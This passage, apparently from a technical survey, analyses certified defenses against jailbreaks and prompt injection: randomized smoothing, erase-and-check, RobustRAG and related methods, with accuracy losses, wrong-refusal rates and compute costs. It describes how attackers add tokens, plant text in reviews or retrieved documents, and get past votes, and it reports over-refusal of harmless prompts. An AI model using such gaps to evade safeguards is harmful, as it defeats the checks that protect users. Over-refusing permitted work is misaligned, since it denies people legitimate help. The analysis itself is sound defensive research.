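At the recommended 70% retention, the model loses almost no accuracy but gets no certificate. The paper gives no MMLU score for the undefended model, so the baseline here is the 90% retention row. Relative to that baseline, certifying a radius of one token lowers the score by at least six points, a radius of three by about 20, and a radius of six by 34. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so these losses amount to 14%, 45% and 79% of the model's lead over guessing. A certificate for five replaced words, the number that flipped the film review, needs a retention rate below 12.9%. Interpolating between the rows gives a score of about 38% at that rate.

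These estimates are optimistic because they assume a perfect safety verdict. They also come from a multiple-choice test, and answer quality would probably fall more on tasks that depend on exact wording.

The paper's main comparison gives a more favorable figure, a "benign accuracy" of 94.1% at 70% retention, against 96.5% for the undefended model. The paper describes benign accuracy as an MMLU score, but its MMLU score at the same retention rate is 67.9%. A difference in scale doesn't explain the gap, because between 70% and 30% retention benign accuracy falls by 28% of its value and the MMLU score by 17%. The MMLU column is the safer guide, since its values are at least plausible for a model of this kind.

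### Answering the original prompt after the vote

These losses all arise because the user receives an answer to a damaged copy of the prompt. A common remedy is to use the copies only to decide whether to answer. If most of them lead to a refusal, the system refuses. Otherwise it runs the model once more on the original prompt. Lin and colleagues specify this rule for DR-Smoothing. Robey and colleagues tried a variant of SmoothLLM that likewise answers the original prompt, and its IFEval score matched the undefended model's at every level of alteration they tested.

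This is safe only if the vote counts refusals. Robey and colleagues print a different rule, under which the system answers the original prompt unless every altered copy produced forbidden content. SmoothLLM is designed for attacks that work on the original prompt but fail on most of the copies. Under the printed rule, the system would answer the original prompt and such an attack would succeed. But in one test on Vicuna, the variant cut the attack success rate from 82% to 43%, so the experiments presumably used some other rule.

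With a vote on refusals, the guarantee still covers a harmful request. Suppose the system refuses such a request and has a certificate for five replaced tokens. If an attacker replaces up to five tokens, the system still refuses and never runs the model on the attacker's full text, so the certificate covers everything the user receives.

The guarantee does not cover the content of an answer. Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to summarize customer reviews, and one reviewer plants a sentence to distort the summary. A certificate may ensure that the chatbot still answers the request rather than refusing it. But the summary comes from a single run on the full text, including the planted sentence, so the reviewer can distort it as easily as if there were no defense. A classifier such as CluCERT doesn't have this problem, because the vote produces the label the user sees.

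Attacks that get past the vote may also do more damage than before. The original SmoothLLM returns a response that its judge has already classified as acceptable. With the remedy, the user receives a new response that the judge has not checked. A guard filter could check it, but that adds a step and another source of wrong refusals.

If the system answers the original prompt, quality should fall only through wrong refusals. When the vote wrongly refuses a share w of harmless requests, and these are no harder than the rest, the defended score is

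D = (1 − w) × U.

If refusals explain DR-Smoothing's fall from 61.6% to 58.0% on Qwen2.5, the system refused about 6% of the IFEval prompts. The version with randomly chosen repairs would have refused 15%, which seems high for requests as harmless as a letter about voting. Lin and colleagues may instead have scored answers to the repaired copies, as they do in the letter example. Their scores would then measure the quality of damaged answers, and a system that followed their stated rule could do better.

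RESTA, the method of Hase and colleagues, adds random noise to the embeddings of the user's text. It chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the response by a vote among ten noisy copies, then generates the rest from the original prompt without voting. The method relies on the fact that responses that begin as refusals tend to remain refusals.

At one noise level, RESTA lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score only from 61.5% to 57.7%, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by a third, from 47% to 31.4%. The score fell this much even though RESTA adds noise only while the model writes the first 20 tokens. Perhaps those tokens often determine the format. For example, a response that starts in capitals has already broken a rule against them. With half as much noise, the IFEval score was 44.4%, but one type of attack still succeeded half the time, compared with 84.1% without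 a defense. Hase and colleagues claim no certificate for RESTA, and the model writes everything after the twentieth token with the attacker's full text in its prompt.

### Wrong refusals as the remaining cost

When a system answers the original prompt, measuring its quality mostly means counting wrong refusals. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that leaves the model unchanged, and counts false alarms separately from answer quality. That separation is sensible, but the paper counts false alarms on IFEval, whose prompts seldom resemble harmful requests. A low rate there would not show that the detector accepts harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

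*SoK* (2026), a September survey of jailbreaks and defenses, uses a harder test called XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that look harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8% of them without a defense and 10% with SmoothLLM, a difference of five requests that could easily be chance. When a defense paraphrased each prompt before the model answered, the model refused 33.2% of them.

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) found the same problem with the paraphrasing defense on harmless tasks. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each refused more than 29% of the tasks. Llama's answers won only 15.2% of comparisons against reference answers, while they won 37.5% with the best of the other defenses.

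These results raise a doubt about repair, because paraphrasing is one of the seven operations in SemanticSmooth and DR-Smoothing. A vote can overrule a few mistaken refusals, but not if the model refuses most of the rewritten copies of a delicate question. Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness only on IFEval, so their results don't show whether this happens. Even the 2026 papers that report scores here tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the loss on current models could be quite different.

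The settings that produce a certificate handle delicate requests worse than SmoothLLM's light alterations do. If the system keeps 25% of the words in the question about killing a frozen program, about 19% of the copies contain "kill" but not "program". If the filter flags only those copies, a majority vote lets the question through. But a majority vote can seldom certify the refusal of a short harmful request. At the very low threshold that Chen and colleagues used instead, the system would refuse the programmer's question almost every time.

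## Limiting the guarantee to one part of the system

A system can use a guard filter to check altered copies of a prompt while the main model answers the original. The main model then runs only once, and the proof covers only the filter's classification of a request as harmful. The remaining drawbacks are wrong refusals and the computing needed for the filter's many checks, though a filter can be much smaller than the model it guards.

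Some providers already run separate filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but without provable guarantees. Chen and colleagues also discuss certifying a language model's output, but they focus on a safety filter because it yields practical certificates.

The guarantee ensures that an attacker cannot get a request past the filter by disguising it, provided the filter would catch the plain version. It does not cover requests that the filter misses in plain form, so its value depends on how good the filter is.

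### Erase-and-check in three versions

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2025, is the clearest example. The designer chooses d, the largest number of added tokens to defend against. A filter then checks the whole prompt and a series of shortened versions, each with up to d tokens erased. If it flags any of them, the system refuses the request.

The proof is short. Suppose an attacker adds six tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request, and d is ten. The version with the last six tokens erased is exactly the original request, so if the filter flags the original, the system refuses, whatever the six tokens are.

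The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. Kumar and colleagues consider three threat models:

- If the tokens can only come at the end, the filter checks the full prompt and d shortened versions, which makes d + 1 checks.
- If they form one block anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the system must try every block of up to d tokens, or 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 checks.
- If they can be scattered, it must try every possible set of up to d tokens. The number of checks grows roughly as n to the power of d.

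The table gives the number of checks for d = 6.

| Position of the added tokens | Prompt of 14 tokens | Prompt of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 70 | 1,186 |
| Scattered | 6,476 | about 85 billion |

In all three cases, the certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, so researchers can measure it without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues report 92% over 520 requests for a filter built on Llama 2. They report 100% over 120 requests for DistilBERT, a small text classifier they trained for the task. Even with no misses in 120 requests, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5%.

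A larger d does not lower the certified detection rate, but it makes the system reject more harmless requests. When the system defended against 20 tokens added at the end, it passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But these prompts, which ChatGPT wrote, were easy to recognize as harmless. A typical one asks for the basic principles of supply and demand, and none of the published examples resembles a harmful request the way the XSTest questions do.

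The prompts were also short, averaging about 14 tokens, which kept the running time down. With DistilBERT on one data-center processor, checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds when the attacker could scatter two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. For a single block of tokens, the time leveled off at 0.30 seconds, because a 14-token prompt contains no blocks longer than 14 tokens. A 200-token prompt would need 3,811 checks against a block of up to 20 tokens, compared with 106 for a 14-token prompt.

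Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This detected more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but it gives up the certificate, because the check may skip the one version that matters.

The certificate covers only added text, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who rewords the request. In 2026 tests by Lin and colleagues, an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies succeeded 60% of the time against undefended Qwen2.5-7B and 34% of the time when the model was defended with erase-and-check.

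### How wrong refusals add up

If each check wrongly flags a harmless request with probability e, independently of the others, the share of harmless requests refused after m checks is

w = 1 − (1 − e)^m.

Defending against 20 adversarial tokens at the end of a prompt takes 21 checks. If each check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the system refuses about 2% of them. With 2,000 checks, it refuses 86%.

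The filter's errors are not independent in practice, because the shortened versions share most of their words. A filter that correctly passes a question about supply and demand will probably also pass it with two words missing. If the filter always gave every version of a request the same verdict, the refusal rate would stay at 0.1% however many checks it ran. The true rate should normally lie between 0.1% and the formula's result.

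The test with six scattered tokens suggests that the correlation is strong. An average prompt had about 6,500 versions, yet the DistilBERT system passed 99.2% of harmless prompts, refusing one of 120. If errors were independent, the filter would have to err less than once in half a million checks to refuse so few. Training helped, because the examples labeled safe included shortened harmless prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, only an instruction to treat short or incomplete requests as harmless. Its accuracy fell faster as the erased blocks grew, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens.

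The question about killing a frozen program is particularly likely to be refused, because it may look harmful with its ending removed, and one flagged version is enough for a refusal.

Lin and colleagues found a much larger performance loss than Kumar and colleagues had. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.6% without a defense and 34.4% with erase-and-check. Lin and colleagues say this is because the method tends to refuse harmless requests and has no step that restores the damaged prompt. The lack of a repair step can explain only part of the loss, because erase-and-check only labels a prompt and the main model never has to answer a shortened version. A repair step could at most help the filter judge the shortened versions correctly.

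If refusals account for the whole drop, the system refused about 44% of the IFEval prompts. The same calculation gives 49% for Vicuna, 53% for Llama 2 and 25% for GPT-3.5. These figures should be similar if a separate filter with fixed settings was used, because it would refuse the same prompts regardless of the model. The spread suggests that each model may have acted as its own filter, or that the settings differed. The main text of the paper doesn't specify the filter or the erase length. IFEval prompts also tend to be longer than those of Kumar and colleagues, so there are more versions to check, and they differ from the examples used to train the DistilBERT filter. The 34.4% therefore shows how badly the method can do with an unsuitable filter or setting, but it isn't an unavoidable result of the proof.

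### Lowering the vote threshold

Erase-and-check refuses a request if the filter flags even one version. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same versions could certify an added ending of at most half the erase length, or 10 tokens instead of 20. Smoothing by random deletion can also use a threshold below one half, which enlarges the radius of a "harmful" verdict but can flag more harmless requests.

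Suppose the system keeps 30% of the tokens in each copy, and the filter flags 98% of the copies of a harmful request. By the deletion certificate, the share of copies that it is certain to flag after an attacker replaces r tokens is

0.98 − (1 − 0.7^r) = 0.7^r − 0.02.

This is 68% for one replaced token and 47% for two, so a majority vote certifies only one. It is 6.2% for seven and 3.8% for eight, so a threshold of 5% certifies seven.

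Suppose 1,000 harmless requests vary in how suspicious they look in fragments. The filter flags 60% of the copies for each of ten requests, 30% for another 20, 10% for another 70, 2% for another 200, and 0.1% for the remaining 700. The table's figures hold if the system runs enough copies to measure these shares accurately.

| Vote threshold | Replaced tokens certified | Harmless requests refused |
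|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1% |
| 20% | 4 | 3% |
| 5% | 7 | 10% |
| 1% | 9 | 30% |
| 0.005% | 10 | 100% |

Although the refusal figures are invented, the pattern is general. Lowering the threshold can only add refusals, and below some point, lowering it further barely increases the radius. In this example the radius can never exceed ten, because with 11 replaced tokens the proof can't guarantee that even one copy will be flagged.

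The example's detection rate is also optimistic. At 30% retention, a filter that passes harmless fragments can flag 98% of the copies only if the request has at least 11 telling words. If the request has three telling words, about the average that Chen and colleagues found, the filter can flag at most 66%. At that rate, a majority vote certifies nothing, and the 5% threshold certifies two tokens.

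A low threshold also makes it easier to provoke refusals on purpose. Suppose a chatbot reads a web page on which a vandal has replaced one word with an alarming one. At 30% retention, that word appears in 30% of the copies. If the filter flags those copies, they are enough to trigger a refusal at a 5% threshold. Under a majority vote, the vandal would need to replace at least two words.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Chen and colleagues' extreme threshold of 0.0046% for a filter that judges pictures and text together. The filter checks 10,000 altered copies of each input, so a single flagged copy exceeds the threshold. The formula for compounding errors holds for each request because the system draws the copies independently. If the filter wrongly flags, on average, one in 10,000 copies of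 a harmless request, the system refuses that request 63% of the time.

Even so, the certified changes to the text are small. On examples where the picture and the text are harmful only in combination, Delattre and colleagues certified their defense against an average of about three tokens added at the end of the text, or 0.33 tokens replaced anywhere in it, together with a change to the picture. They report that smoothing lowers ordinary accuracy, mainly because it corrupts the text. When defending against added endings, they limit this loss by corrupting only the space where an attacker could add tokens.

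### Reading retrieved documents separately

A certified filter would not stop the planted review in the earlier example from distorting the shop's summary. When the untrusted text comes in separate documents, a system can limit each document's influence on the answer instead of deleting words at random.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) limits the guarantee to the retrieved documents in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Its method, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question from each document separately and then combines the answers. The threat model allows an attacker to write text of any content and length in a fixed number of the retrieved documents, usually one of ten. The radius is therefore measured in documents.

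For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. A poisoned page pushes the lowest-ranked of ten genuine pages out of the search results, leaving nine. If six of these support the right answer and three support another, the attacker can raise the wrong answer to only four votes.

Free-form answers need another step, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. With ten usable answers, it keeps only keywords that appear in at least two of them. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the documents. If one poisoned page names Mount Fuji, "Fuji" appears in only one answer and is discarded. The attacker can still bring a word that appears in one genuine answer up to the threshold of two, so the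 certification procedure tries every combination of such words and records the worst result.

The table gives the results for Llama 2 with ten documents, one of which the attacker controls. The biography scores come from a second model that rated the texts from 0 to 100.

| Task | Undefended | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice news questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
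| Short answers, news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, general knowledge | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

These models are now dated, and with only 100 questions per task (50 for biographies), differences of a few points mean little. Still, accuracy on questions falls far less than it does with smoothing by deletion at the rates required for a certificate, because the model reads each document whole and several web pages often contain the same answer.

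Biographies lose more because keywords preserve little of a long text. For these, Xiang and colleagues also tried combining the model's predictions from the documents one token at a time. When the predictions do not clearly agree on the next token, the system uses the token the model would write without the documents. In one setting, this raised the biography score to 70.6, close to the undefended model's score, but the certified score fell to 38.8. The certified score is estimated from a sample of the possible outputs, so it is not a strict guarantee.

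The method is weakest on questions that require combining facts from different documents, which Xiang and colleagues leave to future work. Putting several documents in each group helps the model combine them, but it leaves fewer independent answers to outvote a poisoned one. With another model, Mistral-7B, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. If the attacker controls half of the documents, certified accuracy is zero however they are grouped. Xiang and colleagues argue that a search engine makes this unlikely, which is plausible for a popular question but less so for an obscure one with few genuine pages.

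RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system. Reading ten documents separately takes less than ten times as long as reading them together because each reading covers only one document.

### Adding noise only where the attacker can act

Some inputs have a fixed set of fields, only some of which an attacker can change. In network traffic, for example, an outside attacker can choose the port and the size of the packets they send, but not how many bytes the server returns. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, July 2026) presents a defense for language models that sort network connections into normal traffic and several kinds of attack. The method adds bell-curve noise only to the fields that the attacker controls, which are 14 of 25 in one data set. The radius formula is the same as for images, but the guarantee covers only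 changes to those fields.

On that data set, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the system abstained on 68% of connections when the noise covered all fields and on 8% when it covered only the attacker's fields. Limiting the noise in this way also raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 from 4% to 76%.

But this comparison favors the new method, because the model had been trained with noise only in the attacker's fields. Li therefore also trained models with noise in all fields. The table gives the certified accuracy at the same radius when each model is tested with the kind of noise it was trained on.

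| Data set and model | Attacker's fields, 2 noisy copies | All fields, 2 noisy copies | Attacker's fields, 4 noisy copies | All fields, 4 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, Llama 3 | 76% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 68% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, Llama 3 | 82% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, Llama 3 | 4% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
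| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 10% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

With two noisy copies of each training example, restricting the noise helps by 4 to 19 points on one data set but fails badly on another. With four copies, it helps in most cases. Whether a model is trained with noise appears to matter more than which fields receive it. In the four cases where Li tested models trained without noise, certified accuracy was between 14% and 57%, compared with 68% to 100% after training with noise in the attacker's fields.

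The loss in ordinary accuracy can be small. On CIC-IDS-2018, a normally trained model classified about 84% of connections correctly, compared with 82% for the smoothed Llama 3 system. But the radius of 0.05 is also small, because it limits the combined change across all the attacker's fields. Covering an attacker who shifts each of the 14 fields by 0.05 requires a radius of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187. Certified accuracy at that radius is 69% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen3.

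Each certificate takes more than 200 runs of the model, which Li says rules out real-time use. The certificate also depends on the list of fields being correct. An intruder who has already taken over the server can change the number of bytes it returns, and the certificate does not cover that change.

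## What the extra computing and delay cost

Smoothing can add a few percent to a provider's computing bill or multiply it many times. The cost depends mainly on whether the system certifies every decision or only takes a vote, and on whether it sends the copies of each prompt to the large model or to a small filter. At the prices assumed below, a vote on ten copies of a prompt, followed by an answer, costs about a cent, while a full certificate for the same prompt can cost $100.

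### Why a certificate needs more copies than a vote

A certificate rests on an estimate of p, the share of copies that give the right verdict. The chance that N copies all agree is p multiplied by itself N times. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p is the value that makes this chance one in a thousand:

lower bound = 0.001^(1/N).

For ten copies, the bound is 0.501. Ten matching verdicts are weak evidence because a model that was right on only half of its copies would still get all ten right about once in a thousand tries.

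The table applies the bound to deletion at 10% retention and to images with noise of strength σ. The fourth column is for daily service, where the system runs a vote of that size but doesn't calculate a radius. It shows how many replaced words the vote can withstand and still be right 99% of the time, if the model makes no mistakes on unaltered words.

| Copies | Lower bound if all agree | Replaced words certified | Replaced words a served vote withstands | Image radius certified |
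|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0 | 1 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 5 | 4 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 6 | 5 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 6 | 6 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 6 | 6 | 3.81σ |

With deletion, 217 copies that all give the same result are enough to certify six words, the maximum at this retention rate. For images, the radius keeps growing with the number of copies, which helps explain why image researchers typically run 10,000 to 100,000 copies.

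The system also needs many copies when the share giving the right answer is barely above the level required for certification. To certify a text against five replaced words when each copy keeps 10% of the words, that share must exceed 91%. If the true share is 95%, about 440 copies will usually be enough to show that it exceeds 91%, but if it is 91.5%, the system needs about 26,000.

When all copies agree, cutting the rate of false certificates from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, argues however that lowering the rate takes significantly more copies, and that even a 0.1% rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses.

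Using fewer copies per vote in daily service saves money but weakens the protection. The certificate covers an ideal vote over all possible copies, and an attacker who uses the full radius may leave the right verdict with only a narrow majority. In the earlier example, five replaced words left as few as 54% of the copies right, and a vote of ten copies would then produce a right majority only 48% of the time. A company that certifies its system with thousands of copies but serves customers with ten should therefore not advertise the certified radius as the protection its customers receive.

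### The price of a certificate and of a vote

Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million tokens it writes. These are round figures, and the dollar amounts below scale with them. Reading a 1,000-token prompt and writing a 500-token answer then costs 0.35 cents.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* uses 100,000 copies per certificate. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is 100 million tokens, which cost $100, or more than 28,000 times the price of the undefended answer. Most of this expense is avoidable for text. If the system removes words instead of hiding them, each copy at 10% retention has only about 100 tokens, and the price falls to $10. With 1,000 copies, enough for a clear vote, it falls to 10 cents, which is still about 29 times the price of the undefended answer.

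The same paper reports about 450 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips for its full set of certificates. If that total covers its 100 main test prompts at all nine retention rates, each certificate took an average of about half an hour on one chip.

A vote is far cheaper. Ten full answers cost 3.5 cents, ten times the undefended price. If the model gives only a one-word verdict on each copy and then answers the original prompt once, the total is about 1.35 cents, or 3.9 times the undefended price. In general, N short verdicts followed by one answer multiply the bill by about

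1 + N × s,

where s is the share of the undefended bill that goes on reading the prompt. It is 29% in this example. A chatbot that writes long answers to short questions has a small s, so the verdicts add little. For a system that summarizes long documents, s is close to 1, and ten verdicts cost about as much as ten full answers.

The system can also stop a vote as soon as the outcome is settled. If the first six of ten copies give the same verdict, the other four cannot change the majority. Stopping early avoids up to 40% of the verdicts, but only if the copies run in sequence, which makes the user wait longer.

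### Delay and what parallel running can do about it

Lin and colleagues measured running times for DR-Smoothing, which garbles and repairs each copy. The undefended model took 0.7 seconds, two copies took 1.6 seconds and ten took 7.7. Each additional copy added about as much time as an undefended answer, which suggests that the copies ran one after another. At the standard setting of ten copies, the method took eleven times as long as the undefended model, which is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' conclusion that it adds no significant computational overhead.

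The two-copy version did almost as well against the attack Lin and colleagues tested. It cut the attack's success rate on Llama 2 from 49.4% to between 0.5% and 1.0%, depending on how the method altered the copies, compared with 0% to 0.8% for ten copies. But the system answers only if more than half of the copies lead to an answer, so with two copies a single refusal blocks the request. If the model wrongly refuses 5% of the copies of a harmless request, the system refuses that request almost 10% of the time with two copies, but less than once in 10,000 times with ten. Lin and colleagues do not report answer quality for two copies. Their theorem does not cover that setting either, because a 95% chance of success would require the model to refuse 137% of the copies, which is impossible.

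Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) timed a model that reads pictures and text, running on four A100 processors. The system took about 1.6 seconds for any number of copies up to about 50, because the processors could handle that many at once. It took 2.8 seconds for 100 copies and 38 seconds for 1,000.

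A commercial service may not have that spare capacity. Seferis and colleagues note that providers run different users' requests together in batches, so the copies would need the same space as other customers' requests.

A provider can also shorten the delay by writing the answer while the vote is still running and holding it back until the vote ends. The user then waits for whichever takes longer instead of for both in turn. The only computing wasted is what the system spends answering requests it then refuses.

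### Why stored computation helps little

When two prompts begin with the same tokens, a language model can process the shared beginning once and reuse the stored result. Smoothing prevents most of this reuse because its copies of a prompt differ from one another almost from the first word. When each copy keeps only 10% of the tokens, nine copies in ten lack the first token.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, the defense stores results only for the fixed part of the prompt, such as the deployer's instructions. If a prompt has 900 tokens of fixed instructions followed by 100 from the user, each copy of the prompt needs new computation for at most 100 tokens. This suits a customer-service bot with long instructions and short questions, but not a system that reads long documents from strangers.

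Shortening the copies saves more time. Huang and colleagues compared AdaptDel with RanMASK, an older method that blanks out words but leaves each copy at full length. For each certificate, they used 1,000 copies to choose the verdict and 4,000 to calculate the radius. On one A100 processor, AdaptDel took 2.1 to 4.1 seconds per text, depending on the data set, and RanMASK took 9.3 to 14.6. Calculating the radius itself took less than 5% of the time.

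### Smoothing a small filter instead of the large model

AdaptDel is also fast because its classifier is far smaller than a chat model. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, each certificate costs between 0.2 and 0.35 cents, no more than one undefended answer in the example above.

A company that wants a certificate for every request can therefore afford one if a small filter makes the decision. If one run of the filter uses a fraction f of the computing that the main model uses for an answer, N copies multiply the total bill by

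1 + N × f.

When f is 1%, ten copies add 10% to the computing bill, 100 copies double it and 1,000 copies multiply it by 11. Deleting words lowers these figures, because processing a copy with a tenth of the words takes roughly a tenth of the computing. A hundred such copies would add about 10% instead of 100%.

Sending only suspicious requests to the vote would save more computing, but the guarantee would no longer cover the whole system, because an attacker's request that gets past the first, uncertified check never reaches the vote.

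### Getting a certificate from fewer runs

Seferis and colleagues report that the usual tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies can be cut by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Their system adds noise to the picture in a prompt, lets the model answer, and uses a second model to label each answer harmful or harmless. The certificate covers only changes to the picture, and labeling adds another model run for every copy.

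The saving comes from accepting a smaller radius. They derive an approximation for the average radius from n copies, as a share of what unlimited copies would give:

1 − 1.64 × z / √n,

where z depends on the confidence level and is about 3.29 in their tests. This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. Their measurements on LLaVA 1.6, a 2024 model, were close to it. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and half of the radius from 10,000. Certified accuracy fell less, by about 10% and 15% respectively. The paper's abstract calls the loss minimal, which is generous for a radius cut in half, but the trade will often be worth making. The formula also predicts from a handful of copies which prompts will never get a certificate, so a system can give up on them early.

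*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to avoid the repeated runs altogether. It runs an image classifier once, calculates how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, and uses this to estimate how the noisy copies would vote. It then draws its 100,000 samples from that estimate instead of from the model. The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, one classifier took 1.4 seconds instead of 690.9, which is 494 times faster.

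These certificates depend on the estimate, and the paper's own results cast doubt on it. With ordinary smoothing, which runs the noisy copies, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without noise got the vote right on 8.4% of images, slightly worse than guessing among ten categories. The new method's figure is 85.4% for a classifier trained the same way and smoothed with the same noise. On ImageNet the figures are 0.4% and 67.0%. The estimate seems to describe how the classifier behaves on clean images, not how it votes on noisy copies. The radius formula applies only to the noisy vote, so although the new method is faster, the proof doesn't appear to cover its certificates.

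In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) openly give up part of the guarantee for speed. They run the full certificate on a few hundred sample inputs, then set a confidence threshold for a single noisy run so that, on average, the system wrongly approves at most 5% of future inputs. An approval is wrong if an attacker has flipped the decision and the system still treats it as safe.

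On ImageNet, this takes 51 runs per image, 50 for the vote and one for the approval, instead of 2,000. Certified accuracy at a small radius falls from 56.1% to 48.5%. If the system runs the full certificate on images that fail the quick check, it certifies about as many images as before, but the average rises to 829 runs per image, which is only 2.4 times fewer than 2,000.

The quick check does worse on text. For a classifier that sorts news items by topic, certified accuracy against one inserted token fell from 84.7% to 66.3%. Against three inserted tokens, it fell from 60.3% to 23.5%.

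An average guarantee is also a poor fit for jailbreaks. If 1% of requests to a chatbot are harmful, the system could wrongly approve every one of them and stay well within the 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may not hold for rare classes, and assume that attackers do not control which kinds of input arrive. A provider could calibrate the check on harmful requests alone, but the sample would need to resemble future harmful requests, which attackers choose. The guarantee is better suited to the uses the researchers suggest, such as auditing large data sets and monitoring robustness.

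Another approach is to build a classifier whose output provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate as its input changes, so a single run yields a full certificate. *LipNeXt* extends this to image models with billions of parameters. In a comparison that Zargarbashi and colleagues compiled, its largest model had a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet, against 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 runs of a different model. A provider cannot add this limit on the rate of change to an existing language model, because it depends on how the network is built.

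### What the bill would mean for a provider

Computing is already a very large expense for AI companies. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. The $8.945 billion expense equals 55 cents for every dollar of that revenue. This figure does not separate spending on answering customers from spending on other work, such as training new models.

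Suppose half of it, about $4.5 billion, was spent on answering customers. The table uses the filter and prompt from the earlier examples to show what different defenses would add over six months if Anthropic applied them to every request and its prices and sales stayed the same.

| Defense | Cost of answering customers, compared with no defense | Added cost in six months | Added cost as a share of revenue |
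|---|---|---|---|
| 10 copies through a 1% filter | 1.1 times | $0.4 billion | 3% |
| 100 copies through a 1% filter | 2 times | $4.5 billion | 27% |
| 10 short verdicts from the main model, then one answer | 3.9 times | $12.8 billion | 78% |
| 10 full answers from the main model | 10 times | $40 billion | 247% |

A large provider could absorb the first of these or raise prices slightly to cover it. The second would be a major business decision. The last two are not feasible for every request, though a provider might still sell them as an option for sensitive uses.

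OpenAI had less money to spare in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by capefearadvisors, cites leaked accounts that show OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

A provider that has already paid for processors under a long-term contract can run extra copies on idle ones for little more than the cost of electricity. When the processors are full, the extra copies displace paying work, and the cost is the lost revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts Anthropic's commitments at $441 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's cloud contracts could squeeze margins if demand slows, because customers can leave at any time.

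The incentives change if the deployer, rather than the provider, runs the vote through the provider's paid service. The deployer pays the listed price for every copy, so the provider earns money from the defense.

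## Whether the cost falls as models grow

Most of the losses described so far come from small or dated models. With the same defense, a larger model might lose less accuracy on damaged text, use a smaller share of its total computing for the defense, or support a larger radius. Larger models do read misspelled text somewhat better, but a certificate for text usually requires deleting words, and the evidence shows little advantage for larger models when words are missing. The defense's share of computing can fall sharply if a small filter does the voting. The radius for text grows very little unless the larger model can also work with fewer words.

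### Misspelled and missing words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, added realistic typing errors to test questions in 12 languages. They tested three model families, each in three sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table shows the share of its score each model lost with about one error per ten words. The loss in points, calculated from the same results, is in brackets.

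| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
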